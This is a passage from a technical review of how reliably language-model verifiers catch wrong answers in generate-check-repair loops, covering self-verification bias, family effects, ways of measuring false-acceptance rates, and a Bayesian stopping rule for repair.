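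| Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-o1 judges worthless responses | 75 | Gupta and Joshi |

The table gives only a rough sense of scale, because its rows come from different tasks and the last two are extreme cases. The differences between verifiers aren't always so large. When Yin and colleagues ran programs written by 19 models on the same wrong solutions, the highest and lowest upper limits on *f* were 17 points apart, about the same as the average own-error effect.

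In MirageCheck, the checking procedure in the third row, a model that has accepted an answer solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the two solutions disagree, it turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on, and answers this without seeing either solution. The acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original answer. *f* fell by 33 points on average, but *s* also fell by about 22, so *J* rose by only 11. This gain in discrimination is still larger than the 7-point loss from self-verification in the smaller experiment, and it didn't require another model.

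No comparable number exists for sibling models. Lu and colleagues found slightly larger gains in same-family verification than in self-verification, which is consistent with a smaller penalty for siblings, but gain also depends on the generators' accuracy. Using 18 points for a sibling would probably overstate the effect, but assuming zero would ignore both the trend Lu and colleagues found and the shared mistakes Kim and colleagues measured.

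An engineer who has only rates from other generators can still use the 18 points as a cautious allowance. Suppose a verifier related to her generator has *f* = 0.15 on unrelated models' errors, and an outside verifier has *f* = 0.40. Adding 18 points raises the related verifier's rate to 0.33, so it is still the better choice if the two have a similar *s*. If the outside verifier's rate were 0.25, the allowance would reverse the choice. She would then need to test both verifiers on wrong answers from her own generator, because the uncertainty about the family effect is larger than the 10-point difference between them.

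## Is the cause shared origin or something else?

An engineer should penalise a related verifier only if the relationship itself causes the extra false acceptances. A high *f* within a pair has at least four possible causes, and two of them would operate even if the generator and the verifier had nothing in common:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared gaps in knowledge | A verifier that solves the problem without seeing the answer makes the same mistake |
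| Preference for familiar text | Rewriting or hiding the answer lowers *f*, and the verifier also favours correct answers in a familiar style |
| Subtler errors from stronger generators | *f* rises with the generator's ability, even for unrelated verifiers |
| Harder problems | *f* rises with difficulty, whichever model wrote the answer |

All four causes can act at once. When a large model checks its own work, the verifier has the same gaps as the generator, the text looks familiar to it, the errors come from a strong generator, and many of them occur on hard problems. We would expect a high *f* in self-verification whichever cause matters most, so we can't use it to identify the main cause.

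### Hard problems and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues varied problem difficulty and generator ability separately. Their 15 models made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They defined a problem's difficulty by the failure rate across all the models, so it doesn't depend on any one generator. Every verifier then judged eight answers from each model to each problem, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both.

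As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer correct answers (lower *s*), but *f* showed no consistent trend. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake.

A calculation shows why this would affect *s* more than *f*. Suppose a verifier only compares answers, and it solves 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, whether or not the generator got them right. Its *s* then falls from 80% on easy problems to 40% on hard ones. It accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the generator. If that happens in a tenth of the cases where it errs, *f* rises only from 2% to 6%. Real values of *f* are much higher, so verifiers clearly do more than compare answers, but *s* should still change more than *f*.

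Generator ability had the opposite effect. As generators got stronger, *s* rose slightly and *f* rose a lot, for nearly every verifier and in all three subject areas. For Qwen2.5-72B, *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83, but this compares a Llama generator with a Qwen one, so a family effect could have contributed.

A test with GPT-4o as the only verifier avoids that problem, because GPT-4o was the only OpenAI model among the 15 and every other generator came from another developer. Zhou and colleagues also restricted this test to 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty, which the models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Even so, *f* rose sharply with the generator's strength. Neither family nor difficulty explains this rise well, so the test is the clearest evidence that *f* can depend on the generator without any family effect.

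Both GPT-4o and the weak verifiers had more trouble rejecting errors from strong generators than errors from weak ones. Kim and colleagues found that strong models tend to share errors across families, which could explain the result for GPT-4o. But if shared errors were the cause, the weak verifiers should have had the most trouble with errors from weak generators.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause. A strong generator makes few real errors, so correct answers that the key marks as wrong could form a large share of its supposed errors, and a good verifier would accept them. This effect is real but too small to explain the whole rise in *f* from 0.32 to 0.83, which would require at least 75% of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong to be correct. A share that large is very unlikely, because Zhou and colleagues used a second, model-based check to catch correct answers that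 the automatic comparison had missed.

The errors may be harder to reject because they are subtler, but this is less certain. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators. However, that model may overlook strong generators' errors for the same reasons the verifiers do. For verifiers that reason at length before judging, the effect of generator ability remained, but *f* no longer had the same relationship with difficulty. The finding that difficulty does not affect *f* may therefore not apply to many current verifiers.

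A weaker generator can be a reasonable choice if the verifier is good. On the 181 problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o checked their answers, but only 2.5 points more accurate afterwards.

### Do verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own?

Lu and colleagues looked for such a preference in 12 models, the three smallest from each of their four families. They converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They measured how close each generator's solutions were to the verifier's own solutions to the same problems, then averaged over all problems.

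Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. This was true in both the 24 same-family pairs and the 108 cross-family pairs. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs, but gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a clear trend.

The cross-family result suggests that similarity matters even when two models come from different developers. But in half of the 108 cross-family pairs, both models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Qwen-based DeepSeek families, so shared ancestry could still explain part of the result.

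A correlation with text similarity also can't identify the cause. Two solutions may have similar embeddings because shared gaps led to the same mistake or because a shared style led to the same layout and phrasing, and the similarity score combines both effects.

The similarity score may even reflect ability. It covers all problems, including those that both models solve, and two accurate models will often write similar solutions because they reach the same correct answer. A pair of strong models would then have both a high similarity score and a high *f*, since strong generators' errors are harder to reject. The correlation could appear even if a solution's resemblance to the verifier's own had no effect on the verifier's judgment.

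Lu and colleagues also tried a measure closer to familiarity, the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to each token (roughly, a piece of a word) in the generator's solution. They subtracted each generator's average across verifiers because some generators write text that is predictable to every model. *f* still rose with this measure, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them.

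The slope for gain was −0.183 across families but +0.043 within them, so the within-family pairs provide no evidence that familiar text makes checking less useful. The adjustment removes differences between generators but not between verifiers. If all text is more predictable to some verifiers, and those verifiers are also more lenient, *f* will rise with predictability even if familiarity has no effect on any single verdict.

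A better test would be to rewrite each wrong solution in another model's style without changing the mistake, then have the same verifier judge both versions. If *f* fell, style would be part of the cause, but if it stayed the same, the mistake itself would be the better explanation.

### The same models before and after training

In their second analysis, Lu and colleagues follow the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families through reasoning post-training, a later stage of training that teaches a model to work through problems. This training improved problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-verification, both families then accepted more wrong answers and gained less from checking, although they also rejected fewer correct answers. Gains from cross-family verification increased, especially for Qwen3.

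Shared origin can't be the whole explanation for this change. A model that checks itself has the same origin as its generator both before and after post-training, yet its *f* increased.

But post-training changed the generator and the verifier together, so the new verifier was judging errors from a stronger generator, which are harder for any verifier to reject. An experimenter could separate the two changes by having the old and new versions of the model each judge both sets of errors. If both versions accepted more errors from the new generator, subtler errors would explain the increase. If only the new version did, a preference for its own output or a shared gap would be more likely.

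The cross-family improvement is also hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as different families. When Qwen3 judges solutions from its own base model, the result goes into the cross-family average, even though the two models are very closely related.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tracked generation and self-verification during training. They found that better generation did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification, even on the same task. If a model's errors become subtler while its ability to check them barely improves, *f* will rise in self-verification even if the model has no bias towards its own answers.

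### Solving the problem again without seeing the answer

Stronger generators and harder questions can't fully explain why models accept their own errors. Jin and colleagues found this tendency in all six of their vision-language models, and it persisted after they adjusted for both factors. The main remaining explanations are shared gaps and familiar text, and hiding the answer is a good way to distinguish between them. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer because the text looks familiar, it should do better when it can't see the text.

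Jin and colleagues took a sample of wrong answers about medical images and had each model answer the same questions again in a fresh context, with its original answer hidden. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. A stricter scoring of 1,503 wrong answers gave these results:

| New answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 125 | 8.3% |
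| Same error, or one compatible with it | 1,138 | 75.7% |
| Different error, or unclear | 240 | 16.0% |

They also turned this procedure into a verifier that accepts an answer if it agrees with the new one. Averaged over five datasets, its *f* was 89.6%, compared with 72.9% when the same models judged the answer directly. *J* fell from 11 points to 5. Hiding the answer therefore made the verifier worse, whereas we would expect it to help if familiar text were the main problem. A lenient comparison between the two answers may explain some of the false acceptances, but is unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

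This is good evidence that a model's own errors are stable, but weaker evidence that related models share them. A model that gets the same image and question twice will often give the same answer, whatever caused its first mistake. To find out whether two related models share a gap, an experimenter would have to give the question to the second model and see whether it makes the same mistake more often than an equally capable, unrelated model does.

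In the smaller experiment by Jin and colleagues, the models on average preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, so a uniform preference for their own output can't fully explain the results. However, the difference was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

A preference for familiar text could explain the models' extra acceptance of their own correct answers, but so could using their own answers as the answer key. The judges that Kim and colleagues studied did the latter, and they would show the same pattern without preferring any style. This experiment adjusted for differences between verifiers, generators and datasets, but not between individual questions, so it doesn't rule out the second explanation.

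### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the error fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Sometimes the wrong solution was in the user's message, and sometimes it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The 2,047 test cases ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. For each of 14 open models without reasoning training, Tsui measured how often the model went on to reach the correct answer, and calculated:

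blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own reply, its recovery rate is 64.5% lower for its own errors, which was also the average drop across the 14 models. This measure differs from *B* in Han's theory, which is the share of wrong answers that a verifier always accepts.

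The experiment shows that a model can have the knowledge to correct an error and still fail to use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, which would hardly be possible if the model lacked that knowledge. Models with reasoning training showed little or no gap.

Shared gaps and familiar wording can't explain the difference, because the same model saw the same error in identical text in both places. Tsui attributes the difference to conversational role, meaning whether the text appears as the user's or the model's, and makes no claim about authorship. The models tested had not written the errors they failed to correct.

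The 64.5% is a relative loss of accuracy measured with inserted errors, so it is not a suitable estimate of *f* or *B*. Han misreads it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

The role effect also can't explain most of the evidence on self-verification. Lu and colleagues presented every solution to the verifier as a student's answer, and Jin and colleagues used a fresh context that didn't identify the author. In both cases the verifier received its own answer as someone else's, the condition in which the models in Tsui did well. The effect matters for loops where a model checks its answer within the same conversation, and engineers can probably avoid much of it by sending the answer to the verifier in a new conversation.

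Tsui also tested real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is close to the 8.3% that Jin and colleagues found for medical images, though the tasks were very different. Both results suggest that a model can't correct most of its own errors however they are presented, which fits with the errors coming from gaps in knowledge. Neither result gives a value for *f*, because a verifier can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

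### A capable relative or a weaker outsider?

For an engineer choosing a verifier, the evidence for ability is better than the evidence for family.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* also measures how well a model chooses among its own solutions. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of the 86 problems. At least one was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one on only 41.9%. On the 11 problems that make up the difference, it had written a correct solution and chosen a wrong one. Of the two models in the study, the stronger generator had the larger gap between these rates, and majority voting did not close the gap.

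The 3.5-point gain from the stronger outside verifier and the 2.3-point loss from the weaker one fit the view that ability matters, though both could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that changing families helped, because a stronger verifier from the same family might have done equally well.

A weak outsider can also have a lower *f* and still be the worse choice. Suppose 60% of the generator's answers are correct, and compare these two verifiers:

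| Verifier | *s* | *f* | *s*/*f* | Precision | Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable relative | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 75.0% | 60 |
| Weaker outsider | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 72.4% | 180 |

The outsider accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects three times as many correct ones. Its *f* would have to be below 0.35 to give better precision than the relative. This pattern is realistic, because Lu and colleagues found that smaller models reject more correct answers. In a repair loop, those rejections can also trigger repairs that damage correct answers.

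With a very strong generator, the choice of verifier may make little difference. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generator got stronger. Both verifiers missed many of the errors, and neither improved the strongest generators' accuracy by more than about 10 points.

An engineer choosing between a verifier related to her generator and an unrelated one can get some idea of the cause by having both solve a sample of problems that the generator got wrong, without seeing its answers. If the related verifier often repeats the generator's mistakes and the unrelated one doesn't, the related verifier and the generator probably share a gap, and there is a good case for the unrelated one even if it is somewhat weaker. If neither repeats the mistakes but the related verifier still accepts the wrong answers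 when it sees them, she should try rewriting the answers or showing only the final result before she changes models. If both repeat the mistakes, she probably needs a check that uses new evidence, such as running the code or looking up the fact.

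## Can an error rate be measured once and reused?

One experiment can test all three views of the false-acceptance rate. Several generators answer the same problems, which should resemble the ones the loop will face, and the experimenter keeps every wrong answer. Each verifier then judges each wrong answer at least twice, in a fresh context, with the same prompt and no indication of which generator wrote the answer.

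Most published error rates come from simpler experiments. Wherever Wu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, it checked only its own answers, so the verifier's effect can't be separated from the generator's. Jin and colleagues came much closer to the full design with their six models, but each verifier judged each answer only once, so the data don't show how often it would accept the same answer again.

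### Verifier, generator or pair

Suppose generators A and B each supply 100 wrong answers, and verifiers X and Y judge all 200. X and A belong to the same family. Here are three results the experimenter might get:

| What affects *f* | X judges A | X judges B | Y judges A | Y judges B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the verifier | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Verifier and generator, separately | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
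| Also the particular pair | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

If the error rate depends only on the verifier, one rate for X and one for Y are enough. If the generator has a separate effect that is the same for every verifier, X and Y both catch B's errors at a rate 20 points lower than A's. An engineer can then calculate any one of the four rates from the other three. With 12 generators and 12 verifiers, she would need 23 well-chosen rates instead of 144.

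The last row breaks that rule. Based on the other three rates, X should accept 40 + 40 − 60 = 20% of A's errors, but it accepts 40%. The extra 20 percentage points are the pair effect. On its own, X appears to have a fixed rate because this effect cancels out the fact that A's errors are easier to catch, so the effect is visible only when X is compared with Y.

Whether a small pair effect appears can depend on the scale. In the middle row, switching from A to B adds 20 points for both verifiers but multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.7 for X and 2.3 for Y. A regression on log odds, like the one Jin and colleagues used, would show a slight pair effect there. Researchers should therefore publish the raw rates alongside any model they fit.

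### Planted errors

Introducing errors into correct answers is faster than collecting real mistakes, but the measured error rate then depends on how the experimenter introduces them. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined tools that validate GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The tools missed between 43.2% and 80.5% of naturally occurring faulty kernels. Adding artificially constructed kernels changed the ranking of the tools, because the constructed ones contained a pattern that one tool's scan looks for.

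Invented citations show a similar problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three language models tried to spot false references produced in several ways, and all three did worst on those that a language model had written. That model was GPT-5.1, which was one of the three verifiers, but a preference for its own text can't fully explain a result that the other two shared. Anyone who tested these verifiers only on the other kinds of false reference would have underestimated *f* for those written by a language model.

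The 2.0% that Gupta and Joshi list for a model that scores mathematics answers also comes from artificially corrupted answers. The model may be a very good verifier, but we can't tell from that figure how many of a real generator's mistakes it would accept. Planted errors are useful for checking whether a verifier catches one known fault, such as a dropped minus sign, but they are a poor basis for an average rate.

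### Correct answers marked wrong

Even with real errors, a few bad labels can ruin the estimate if the generator is accurate. Suppose the verifier has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and the oracle marks 2% of correct answers as wrong but makes no other mistakes. Out of 10,000 answers:

| Base accuracy | Wrong answers | Correct answers marked wrong | Measured *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 120 | 31.7% |
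| 95% | 500 | 190 | 46.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 198 | 69.9% |

Because the verifier is the same in every row, the rise would look like a generator effect in the crossed experiment. This is less of a concern for Jin and colleagues, whose generators were right only about 41% of the time, than for a study of today's best models on school mathematics.

A remedy that takes fairly little work is to have an expert reread the answers that were marked wrong but that the verifier accepted. In the 95% row, these are 321 of the 690 answers marked wrong. Removing the 171 that are actually correct lowers the estimate to 150/519, or 28.9%. This is slightly too low because 19 correct answers that the verifier rejected are still counted as wrong.

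Labellers can also mark wrong answers as correct, which is harder to fix. The earlier generator made 300 plain slips, which the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and 100 subtle mistakes, which it accepts 90% of the time. If the human labeller misses half of the subtle mistakes, those 50 are left out of the set of wrong answers, and the measured *f* is 75/350, or 21.4%, instead of 30%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for labelling errors when the labeller's error rates are known. The correction assumes that among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect ones, the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. The subtle mistakes violate this assumption because the labeller and the verifier both miss them, so the correction would not recover the 30%.

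### How many wrong outputs?

If a verifier accepts 30 of 100 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for *f* runs from roughly 22% to 40%. Four times as many wrong outputs would halve its width. Finding 100 wrong outputs takes about 250 outputs from a generator that is right 60% of the time, about 2,000 at 95% accuracy, and about 10,000 at 99%. A person or program has to label all of them.

She may not need a narrow interval, though. With *s* = 0.9 and a base accuracy of 60%, precision falls from 86% to 77% as *f* rises from 22% to 40%. At a base accuracy of 95%, it falls only from 98.7% to 97.7%. That could be good enough, unless 23 wrong answers per thousand would be much worse than 13 for her application.

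Measuring a pair effect takes far more data than measuring a single rate because it involves four rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 wrong outputs from each generator and rates near 30%, the margin of error on the pair effect is about 18 points if the four sampling errors are independent. That is as large as the average increase Jin and colleagues found in verifiers' acceptance of their own errors. Having both verifiers judge the same outputs should cancel some of the noise, but an experimenter looking for a smaller effect between sibling models would want several hundred wrong outputs per generator.

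Very low error rates also take many labeled examples to establish. A verifier that accepts 3% of wrong outputs will accept none in a sample of 100 wrong outputs about one time in 20. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem when a language model labels online content. Estimating a small false-positive rate precisely takes many confirmed non-violating items, so the validation budget depends mostly on those. According to the same paper, a convenience sample will give the wrong error rates if the items people see most are also the hardest to label. Avoiding this in a loop means drawing test problems at random from the ones users submit.

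Several wrong answers to one problem provide less information about a checker's false acceptance rate than the same number of wrong answers to different problems. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may account for part of it. If false acceptances were equally correlated, eight wrong answers to one problem would provide as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, wrong answers to separate problems.

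Repeating verdicts has the same limitation. By the formula for effective votes, judging *n* wrong outputs *R* times each gives as precise an *f* as judging this many once:

*nR* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*c*)

Zhang and Martinez found *c* = 0.72 for Qwen3-32B under its standard prompt. At that value, ten verdicts on each of 100 outputs take 1,000 calls but are only about as informative as one verdict on each of 134 outputs. More repeats cannot raise that number above 100/0.72, or about 139.

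### What a second verdict adds

Repeats are useful for a different purpose, estimating *c* itself. Han shows that two per output are enough. The share of wrong outputs accepted both times estimates *m*₂, the mean of *a*², and the formula for the correlation then gives *c*.

For example, a verifier judges 100 wrong outputs twice:

| | Accepted twice | Accepted once | Rejected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
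| Observed | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Expected if verdicts were independent | 9 | 42 | 49 |

It gave 60 acceptances in 200 verdicts, so *f* = 0.3. The correlation is:

*c* = (0.15 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.29

This estimate is rough because it comes from only 100 outputs, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. It still makes the Odds Law look doubtful for this pair. In Han's simulation with 4,000 wrong outputs, two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true value was 0.30.

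Blind spots are much harder to measure, because an error that the verifier always accepts looks almost the same as one that it nearly always accepts. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the wrong outputs and another that accepted each output in that tenth with probability 0.97. Only the first verifier caps precision. Yet an output with *a* = 0.97 passes five checks in a row 86% of the time, so the two sets of results were nearly indistinguishable after five verdicts per output. It passes 50 in a row only 22% of the time, and with 50 verdicts per output Han's method could distinguish the verifiers.

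Collecting fifty verdicts on each of 4,000 outputs takes 200,000 calls. An engineer can avoid most of them by dropping an output as soon as the verifier rejects it, since one rejection proves that the verifier doesn't always accept it. But she still needs enough wrong outputs. If a blind spot covers 1% of errors, a sample of 100 wrong outputs will miss it more than a third of the time.

### Estimating the rates without labels

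Labels are the expensive part of measuring an error rate, so Wu and colleagues tried to do without them. They asked a verifier about each output many times and used only the number of acceptances. If every correct output has the same acceptance probability *s* and every wrong one has *f*, the distribution of counts has two overlapping humps. With *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3 and eight verdicts per output, correct outputs average 7.2 acceptances and wrong ones 2.4.

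This is a two-component binomial mixture. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization, starts with a guess at *s*, *f* and the share of correct outputs. It then estimates how likely each output is to be correct, uses those probabilities to update the three numbers, and repeats until the numbers settle. The fit does not identify which hump contains the correct outputs, so Wu and colleagues assume it is the one with more acceptances.

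They then compared the estimates with rates calculated from true labels. In all eight of their Qwen configurations the method underestimated *f*, by between 0.16 and 0.31. The largest errors for four verifiers, each judging its own answers to GSM8K problems, were:

| Verifier | True *J* | Rate with the largest error | Estimate minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.46 | False acceptance | −0.19 |
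| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | False acceptance | −0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | False acceptance | −0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | False rejection | −0.53 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the Llama failure to its tiny *J*. When *s* and *f* are equal, the two humps coincide, and a 90–10 split fits the counts as well as a 50–50 split. Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so the counts contained almost no information about which answers were correct.

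A lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the error, even for Llama. The method estimated the false-rejection rate at 0.27 from 120 outputs and at 0.077 from 300, but the true value was 0.609. A lack of information should make estimates erratic, but here the larger sample gave a worse estimate. If Llama nearly always accepts certain answers, right or wrong, the algorithm may have classified those answers as the correct group.

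A small *J* doesn't explain the Qwen results, since 0.46 is respectable discrimination. A likelier cause is that some wrong outputs are more convincing than others. Suppose the earlier generator's 1,000 outputs include 600 correct ones, 300 plain slips and 100 subtle mistakes, and the verifier accepts plain slips with probability 0.1 and everything else with probability 0.9. The counts then look like those from 700 correct outputs and 300 wrong ones. The method estimates that *f* is 0.1 and that 70% of outputs are correct, when the true figures are 0.3 and 60%. An engineer who trusted these estimates would expect a precision of 95.5% and get 81.8%. More data would make her more confident in them, because the subtle mistakes produce the same counts as correct outputs.

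This is my inference, but the size and direction of the error match what Wu and colleagues observed. They also tried a beta-binomial version, which allows acceptance probabilities to vary within each group. It estimated Llama's false-rejection rate well from 120 outputs (0.620) but gave unstable results from 300. For Qwen2.5-3B, it overestimated *f* at 0.508, when the true value was 0.364. The biases differed by family, but the experiments covered only three families, with some shared samples, which is too little evidence to use the biases as standard corrections.

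Replacing repeated verdicts with a panel of different models doesn't remove the problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that the usual methods for estimating raters' error rates without true labels assume independent errors. Language models share training data and much else, and if their errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes determine at best a range for each error rate. A modest labelled sample is therefore hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues recommend one for checking whether *J* is near zero, and it can also reveal an underestimate of *f*.

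### Which changes call for a new measurement

Reusing a rate can go badly wrong. People often use a judge's error rates to correct its verdicts and estimate how accurate a model really is. If the judge accepts a share *A* of all outputs, the standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes, is:

*p* = (*A* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose an engineer measures *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on one generator, then switches to another that is also 60% accurate but makes subtler mistakes, which raise *f* to 0.7. The judge now accepts 82% of outputs, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.82 − 0.3)/0.6, or 87%, instead of 60%. The correction divides by *J* = *s* − *f*, so when *J* is 0.03, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate *A* moves the estimate by 33 points.

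*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. It recommends correcting for the judge's errors only where the labelled data cover the new agent and the judge is informative, and giving a range otherwise. This advice is sensible, but the protocol has not yet been tested with live language-model judges.

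The case for measuring again is stronger for some changes than for others:

| What changes | Measure *f* again? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | Yes | Evidence: Zhou and colleagues found large differences between generators |
| The task | Yes | Evidence: Jin and colleagues found higher rates on medical images than on general ones |
| The verifier's harness or checking procedure | Yes | Evidence: both Yin and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found large shifts |
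| The wording of the verifier's prompt | Yes | Inference from the effect of larger changes in procedure |
| The verifier's version | Yes | Inference from the differences between models |
| The generator's prompt or the repair prompt | Yes | Inference: a new prompt can change the mix of errors |
| The number of errors, with the same mix | No, but recalculate precision | Inference from the covariance formula |

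Wu and colleagues likewise advise against transferring rates to a new model family, verifier or repair prompt, but they did not test such transfers. A minor update might well leave *f* almost unchanged.

Rechecking the error rate takes little work when only the verifier has changed. The engineer can run the new version or prompt on the wrong outputs she has already labelled. For 100 outputs, this takes 100 calls and no new labels. A new generator makes different mistakes, so she has to collect and label new outputs.

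## When to stop repairing, given estimated error rates

An engineer can use a verifier's estimated error rates to decide when a repair loop should stop. After each set of verdicts, the loop either returns the current output or sends it to repair. Repair can fix a wrong output (at rate *r*) or ruin a correct one (at rate *d*), so it is worth trying again when the output is probably wrong, but not when it is almost certainly right.

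Wu and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule called VRR-Stop (verify, repair, repeat). Their model of the loop starts from the generator's base accuracy, *p*, and has four rates, *s*, *f*, *r* and *d*.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let *b* be the probability that the current output is correct, given the verdicts so far. Before any verdicts, *b* = *p*. If the verifier then judges the output *n* times and accepts it *k* times, Bayes' rule gives:

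odds of correctness = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*s*/*f*)ᵏ × ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each acceptance multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, as in the Odds Law. Each rejection multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is less than 1 if *J* is positive. The probability *b* is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Now consider one more repair. The output is wrong with probability 1 − *b*, and repair fixes it with probability *r*. It is correct with probability *b*, and repair ruins it with probability *d*. The expected change in accuracy is:

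gain = (1 − *b*)*r* − *bd*

The loop should repair if the gain is positive, which happens when *b* is below the threshold:

*b*\* = *r*/(*r* + *d*)

The loop should stop once the odds of correctness reach *r*/*d*. After a repair, *b* becomes *b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)*r*, and the next verdicts update it again.

The threshold does not depend on the false-acceptance rate, so a lenient verifier changes how sure the engineer can be after four acceptances, but not how sure she needs to be. This holds exactly only within the model. Real repairers usually see the verifier's objections, so a new verifier may also change *r* and *d*.

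Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already derived the same fraction as a limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. If a loop repairs every output in every round and the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches *r*/(*r* + *d*), whatever the starting accuracy. With *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.05, the limit is 88.9%, and a base accuracy of 70% rises to 78.5% after one round and 87.9% after five. Repair moves each output's probability of being correct towards the limit, so it lowers that probability for outputs that start above it.

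### Four acceptances and three different beliefs

Keep those values of *r* and *d*, so *b*\* = 0.889 and the required odds are 8 to 1. The generator has *p* = 0.7, the verifier has *s* = 0.9, and it has just accepted an output four times out of four. Whether to stop depends on what the engineer believes about *f*:

| What she assumes about false acceptance | Odds of correctness | *b* | Decision |
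|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.3, measured on another generator | 189 | 0.995 | Stop |
| *f* = 0.7, measured on this pair | 6.4 | 0.864 | Repair |
| Mean *f* = 0.3, with verdicts on wrong outputs correlated at 0.3 | 23 | 0.959 | Stop |

If the pair's true rate is 0.7 and she uses 0.3, the loop stops too early. The lost accuracy is small, because a repair would only have raised the output's chance of being correct from 86.4% to 87.5%. The bigger problem is that she thinks one in 190 such outputs is wrong, when about one in seven is.

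The opposite mistake reduces accuracy more. If *f* is really 0.3 and she uses 0.7, she repairs an output that is 99.5% likely to be correct and lowers that probability to 94.7%. She should stop after two unanimous acceptances if *f* = 0.3, and after five if *f* = 0.7.

The last row uses Han's Beta model for the wrong outputs and treats the verdicts on correct outputs as independent. At this correlation the decision doesn't change, although the output is eight times as likely to be wrong as under independence. At the correlation of 0.72 that Zhang and Martinez measured for Qwen3-32B, *b* would be 0.886, just low enough for another repair.

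These decisions ignore the compute used by each round of repair and checking. Wu and colleagues allow for a minimum gain, which an engineer can set to account for that compute, but they used zero in all their experiments. If she requires each round to raise accuracy by at least two percentage points, she should stop in all three cases.

### The test with a sabotaged repairer

The main experiment used 500 GSM8K problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as generator, verifier and repairer. The verifier judged each output eight times, and the loop allowed up to five repairs. Wu and colleagues deliberately impaired the repairer, as in the 75-dollar example, by changing numbers or conditions in its copy of each problem. This change, which they call a prompt mismatch, is why *d* was as high as 0.79.

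| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.700 | 0 |
| One forced repair | 0.246 | 1 |
| Five forced repairs | 0.116 | 5 |
| Stop when a majority of verdicts accept | 0.690 | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of verdicts accept | 0.562 | 1.92 |
| VRR-Stop with estimated rates | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop with true rates | 0.694 | 0.89 |

The experiment by Wu and colleagues does not clearly show that the rule is better than leaving the answers alone. The rule's gain over no repair is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8. Wu and colleagues emphasise its gain of 60.6 points over five forced repairs, but that is a weak comparison, because nobody who knew that the repairer was working from altered problems would force it to run five times.

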